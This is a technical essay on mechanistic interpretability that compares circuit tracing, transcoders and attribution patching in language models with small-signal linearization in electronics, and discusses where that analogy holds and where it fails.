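Shabalin and Piotrowski's results strengthen this case. In the later layers of Gemma 3 4B, keeping only the most active neurons matched the MLP's slopes at least as well as a full transcoder did. Larger transcoders also add few features that reappear when training is repeated. In a transcoder with about a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in a second run. That is roughly as many as the layer's 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately. In one training setup, many of the features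 that didn't match neurons had moved little from their random starting directions.

Transcoder features sometimes match the neurons identified for the same task, as they mostly did for addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Other researchers had traced addition in this model to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that matched these neurons, and removing the features' contributions reduced accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 percent.

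The strongest argument for learned features is that many neurons don't have a single meaning. A neuron's largest activations are about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, but its moderate activations are harder to interpret. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in one layer respond, and each also responds to unrelated things. Transcoder features that combine two to four neurons respond more specifically to "red". Some transcoder features also represent specific word pairs that no single neuron represents. Graphs that keep only the most active neurons have lower replacement scores than graphs from some open transcoders, so the neuron graphs leave more of the computation unexplained.

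Researchers can also initialize the transcoder's encoders to point in the directions of actual neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, this raised the share of features whose encoders resembled a neuron's from 11 to 92 percent, and training reached the same loss sooner. This ties the features more closely to the model's own parts, but a feature that resembles a neuron can still activate on different inputs than the neuron does. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that their neuron features were typically active about a third as often as the neurons they matched.

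## Where does the comparison with electronics fail?

The comparison fails mainly because changes to a language model's input can be too large for a linear approximation. Engineers choose an operating point and keep the signal small enough for the approximation to hold around it. In a language model, the prompt sets the operating point, whether or not the network is close to linear there, and replacing even one word can move the network far from that point. Researchers also haven't agreed on a list of a network's parts or a limit on the approximation's error.

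No published work seems to compare circuit tracing with small-signal analysis in full, so the analogy should be tested point by point.

### Linearization in control engineering

Ameisen and colleagues go no further than a remark about Taylor approximations, and Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez take their version of linear response from physics. The closest relative comes from control engineering. Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, runs a network on one input and computes two matrices of tangent slopes there:

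δh ≈ B δx

δy ≈ C δh

Here x is the input, h lists all the hidden activations, and y is the output. B describes how easily the input changes each neuron's activation, and C describes how strongly each neuron directly affects the output. Moon then finds the eigenvectors of BBᵀCᵀC, which serve as the network's internal modes, and ranks them by their Hankel singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues.

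One example network has one input, one output and two hidden layers of two neurons each. At an input of 0.5, B is (0.740, −0.238, 0.464, 0.073) and C is (0, 0, 0.689, −0.438). Its only mode has a value of 0.288. The first neuron of the first layer accounts for 66 percent of it, and the first neuron of the second layer for 26 percent. In a slightly larger network, the two modes have values of 0.198 and 0.003, so nearly all of the local response follows one direction.

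Moon's values are just the singular values of the network's ordinary Jacobian, so they contain less information than their name suggests. Here, multiplying C by B gives 0.689 × 0.464 − 0.438 × 0.073 = 0.288, which is the slope of the output with respect to the input. Engineers learn more from such values in systems that evolve over time, but Moon's networks have no such dynamics. The neuron ranking is also flawed because, with one input, the mode always points along B. A second-layer neuron would therefore keep its 26 percent even if it had no connection to the output.

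Moon doesn't study transformers or check the linear model against real changes, but the printed weights are enough for a quick check. Raising the input from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the output by 0.030, close to the linear model's forecast of 0.029. Raising the input from 0.5 to 2.5 raises the output by 1.27, more than twice the forecast of 0.58.

### What carries over

| Step | Electronic circuit | Language model |
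|---|---|---|
| Find the operating point | Solve nonlinear equations, often by repeated guesses | Run the model once on the prompt |
| Build the linear model | Take each component's slope at that point | Take gradients, or freeze factors, at the prompt's activations |
| Combine effects | Add the responses to separate signals | Add the edges into a feature |
| Move to a new operating point | Recalculate the slopes | Trace the new prompt separately |

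The network has the easier first step, because each of its layers depends only on earlier ones.

Recomputing the linearization for each prompt may sometimes be unnecessary. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) compared the tangent slopes of each transformer block in Gemma-2-2B at 50 activations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity was about 0.8 in early and late layers. It was lower in the middle layers, where it reached about 0.5 for prompts about the same topic. The researchers therefore compute their steering rule once and reuse it on new prompts.

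The score compares only the output directions in which a block responds most strongly, not the input changes that cause the response. Suppose one matrix maps (1, 0) to (1, 0) and (0, 1) to zero, while another maps (0, 1) to (1, 0) and (1, 0) to zero. Their similarity is 1, although they respond to entirely different changes. An attribution graph has to get both ends of each connection right, so a high score doesn't justify reusing a graph.

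### A prompt is both bias and signal

In an amplifier, a constant supply sets the operating point and the signal arrives separately. *Seeking Maximum Linearity of Transfer Functions* (Silva, Comin and Costa, 2016) describes the operating point as the system's state when there is no signal. A language model has no such state, because the words that set its activations are also the information whose effect a researcher wants to explain. To get a signal, the researcher needs a second prompt, and either prompt can then serve as the operating point.

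Engineers can also look for a better operating point. Silva and colleagues slide a window of fixed width along a component's response curve, fit a straight line at each position, and keep the window with the smallest error. For the curve 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), the best window is centred at zero.

The same curve gives the weight an attention head places on one position when it has only two to read from, with x as the gap between their scores. At a gap of 0, the tangent overestimates the effect of a change of 1 by 8 percent. At a gap of 7, it underestimates the effect of a fall of 1 by 42 percent. An engineer would set the gap to 0 to make the tangent more accurate, but a researcher can't, because the head would then divide its attention equally and no longer show the behavior the researcher is trying to explain.

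A researcher cannot shrink the signal by choosing an intermediate word, because no token lies halfway between "Colosseum" and "Louvre". The researcher can add half of the difference between two activations, but there may be no text that produces the resulting activation.

Larger substitutions may partly explain why attribution patching did worse on factual statements than on indirect objects in Zhang and Wang's tests. They swapped names in the indirect-object prompts, but replaced a token with a random one in the factual statements. Random tokens can't be the whole explanation, because they led to errors of only 7 to 44 percent on a task of choosing a larger number.

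### No feedback and no frequencies

Many amplifiers subtract a fraction f of their output from their input. If the gain without this feedback is A, the gain with it is

G = A / (1 + A f)

With f = 0.1, halving A from 100 to 50 lowers G only from 9.1 to 8.3. Feedback therefore makes an amplifier more linear and less dependent on its transistors. This is useful because transistors vary a lot. Silva and colleagues measured current gains from 242 to 437 in a single transistor, depending on the operating point.

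A forward pass has no feedback loop to hold the gain steady when the operating point moves, because signals never return to an earlier layer. A backup head can make up for the loss of an earlier head, but it acts in a later layer, so the feedback formula doesn't apply. A forward pass also has no frequency response, because it has no equivalent of a capacitor, whose effect depends on how fast the signal changes. The model does feed each token it generates back in as input, but choosing a token is a discrete jump, which a linear approximation can't describe.

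Skifstad and colleagues add a feedback controller from outside the network. At each layer, it measures how far the last token's activation is from a target along one direction and adds a correction proportional to that distance. In Gemma-2-2B, this cut the share of toxic continuations from 4.2 to 0.2 percent. This is only weak evidence that the linear model is accurate, because feedback can compensate for its errors.

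### Known parts and learned parts

An engineer starts with a diagram that shows every component, and a few standard equations describe them all. A network's weights also specify its equations exactly, but it is hard to decide which parts to put in the diagram. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with between 300,000 and 30 million features, and each gives a different list of parts for the same model.

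If a small-signal calculation gives the wrong answer, the engineer can check the slopes and the size of the signal. A researcher whose attribution graph makes a wrong prediction also has to consider that the features may not correspond to anything the model uses.

### How much error is too much?

Silva and colleagues describe three versions of the engineer's problem, each starting from a requirement set by the amplifier's application. The application may set both the signal range and the largest acceptable deviation from a straight line. If it sets only the range, the engineer looks for the smallest deviation, and if it sets only the acceptable deviation, the engineer looks for the widest range.

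Circuit tracing has no standard limit on acceptable error. Zhang and Wang recommend distrusting estimates whose warning ratio R exceeds 0.3, a threshold that flagged 40 percent of components in one model. They also tried correcting only estimates with R above 0.1, which gave 97 percent of the full improvement with 28 percent of the computation. These thresholds help allocate computing time, but they don't establish how much error a circuit can contain and still be a good explanation.

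### Beyond the tangent

When a small-signal model isn't enough, engineers can use a piecewise-linear model, a Volterra series or a full simulation. Each has a rough counterpart in circuit tracing.

A piecewise-linear model uses a different linear circuit for each range of the signal or each setting of the switches. The NAND gate in the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture has two inputs, so four linear circuits cover every setting. A network of ReLUs is also linear for each pattern of active units, but 1,000 units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns, far too many to list. For language models, the nearest counterpart to a piecewise-linear circuit is the local replacement model, because only its features' thresholds remain nonlinear. Its features can switch on and off if we rerun it after a change instead of just reading its edges.

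A Volterra series adds products of inputs to the linear model. For a system without memory, it has the form

y = h₀ + Σᵢ hᵢ xᵢ + Σᵢⱼ hᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ + Σᵢⱼₖ hᵢⱼₖ xᵢ xⱼ xₖ + …

In circuits with memory, a Volterra series also includes products of inputs from different moments. Its drawback is the number of coefficients, which grows like dʳ for products of r inputs chosen from d, according to *KVNN* (2026). Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream has 4,096 entries, so each output would need 16.8 million second-order coefficients and 69 billion third-order ones. Work connecting Volterra series to neural networks goes back to at least 1991, according to a survey table in *Interpretable and Frugal Learning Systems Employing Multiresolution Pyramids and Volterra Kernels* (2026).

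Zhang and Wang's second-order correction avoids the long list of coefficients by computing only their combined effect for one patch. But it treats each component separately, and the number of calculations needed to include interactions between components would grow with the square of the number of components.

Activation patching corresponds to full simulation because it reruns the real model. As with circuits, a few exact runs can be combined with a linear model. Zhang and colleagues used exact patches on some prompts to correct attribution patching's average estimates on others. When they used the same patches alone as estimates, the errors were 6 to 15 times as large. So even an inaccurate linear model can contain information that a few exact measurements lack.

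### Bilinear MLPs

In one kind of layer, the second-order term leaves no remainder at all. A bilinear MLP is a gated MLP without the activation function, the variant that did nearly as well as SwiGLU in Shazeer's tests. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, show that its output in any chosen direction is

y = xᵀQx

The matrix Q comes from the weights alone and has one entry for each pair of inputs. If the input changes by δ, the output changes by exactly

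Δy = 2xᵀQδ + δᵀQδ

If a function has the form xᵀQx, with Q symmetric, changing the input by d changes the output by 2xᵀQd + dᵀQd. The first term is the change the tangent predicts, and the second is the entire error in that prediction, however large d is. For the product of two activations, Q has zeros on the diagonal and ½ elsewhere. Moving from (1, 1) to (3, 2) gives 3 from the first term and 2 from the second, for a true change of 5. A researcher can report the 2 as an interaction between the two inputs instead of choosing a rule to divide it between them.

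Q can be large, so Pearce and colleagues split it into eigenvectors vᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ:

y = Σᵢ λᵢ (vᵢ · x)²

Each term depends on a single direction, so no term multiplies different directions together. In a network that recognizes handwritten digits, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for the digit 5 were large, and the top two positive eigenvectors detected the horizontal stroke at the top of the 5. Repeating the training produced similar leading eigenvectors, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. In a language model, the researchers combined this analysis with sparse autoencoder features and found a small circuit that reverses the sentiment of the word after "not".

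The exactness applies to one layer at a time. Each further bilinear layer doubles the highest power of the input, so the output of 32 layers can contain products of more than four billion factors. Attention also needs a different design, and *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) describes a version that replaces the softmax pattern with the product of two linear attention patterns. Each pattern contributes two factors and the copied information contributes a fifth, so the output is a polynomial of degree 5. Transformers built this way perform comparably to standard ones, but a deep model can still have too many coefficients to write out.

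Existing models are the main obstacle. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that gated MLPs with an activation function remain the default, so getting a bilinear MLP means training a model from scratch. Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear layers matched the default's loss when given the same training time, and did marginally worse when given the same amount of data.

### Which habits to borrow

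Before using a small-signal model, engineers work out the range of inputs for which its assumptions hold, as another MIT OpenCourseWare lecture teaches. Researchers could also publish an attribution graph with the largest change it predicted to within a stated error. They could find this limit with tests of proportionality and additivity like those of Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez. It would also help to state which prompt the slopes were taken from, because two studies of the same pair of prompts can get different results, without either being wrong, if they take the slopes from different prompts.

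The size of a change is not enough to judge whether a linearized network remains accurate, whereas for a diode every signal can be compared with the thermal voltage. A modest change in a network can push a feature across its threshold, while a large rotation of the residual stream can leave the normalization denominator unchanged, so that freezing it introduces no error.

The comparison also fails for data sheets. Manufacturers list a transistor's small-signal values at typical bias currents, and a designer can bias the transistor at one of those currents. A similar table of effects for a network's neurons would do little to explain a single answer, because the neurons that matter most on one prompt are mostly different from those that matter most on the next.
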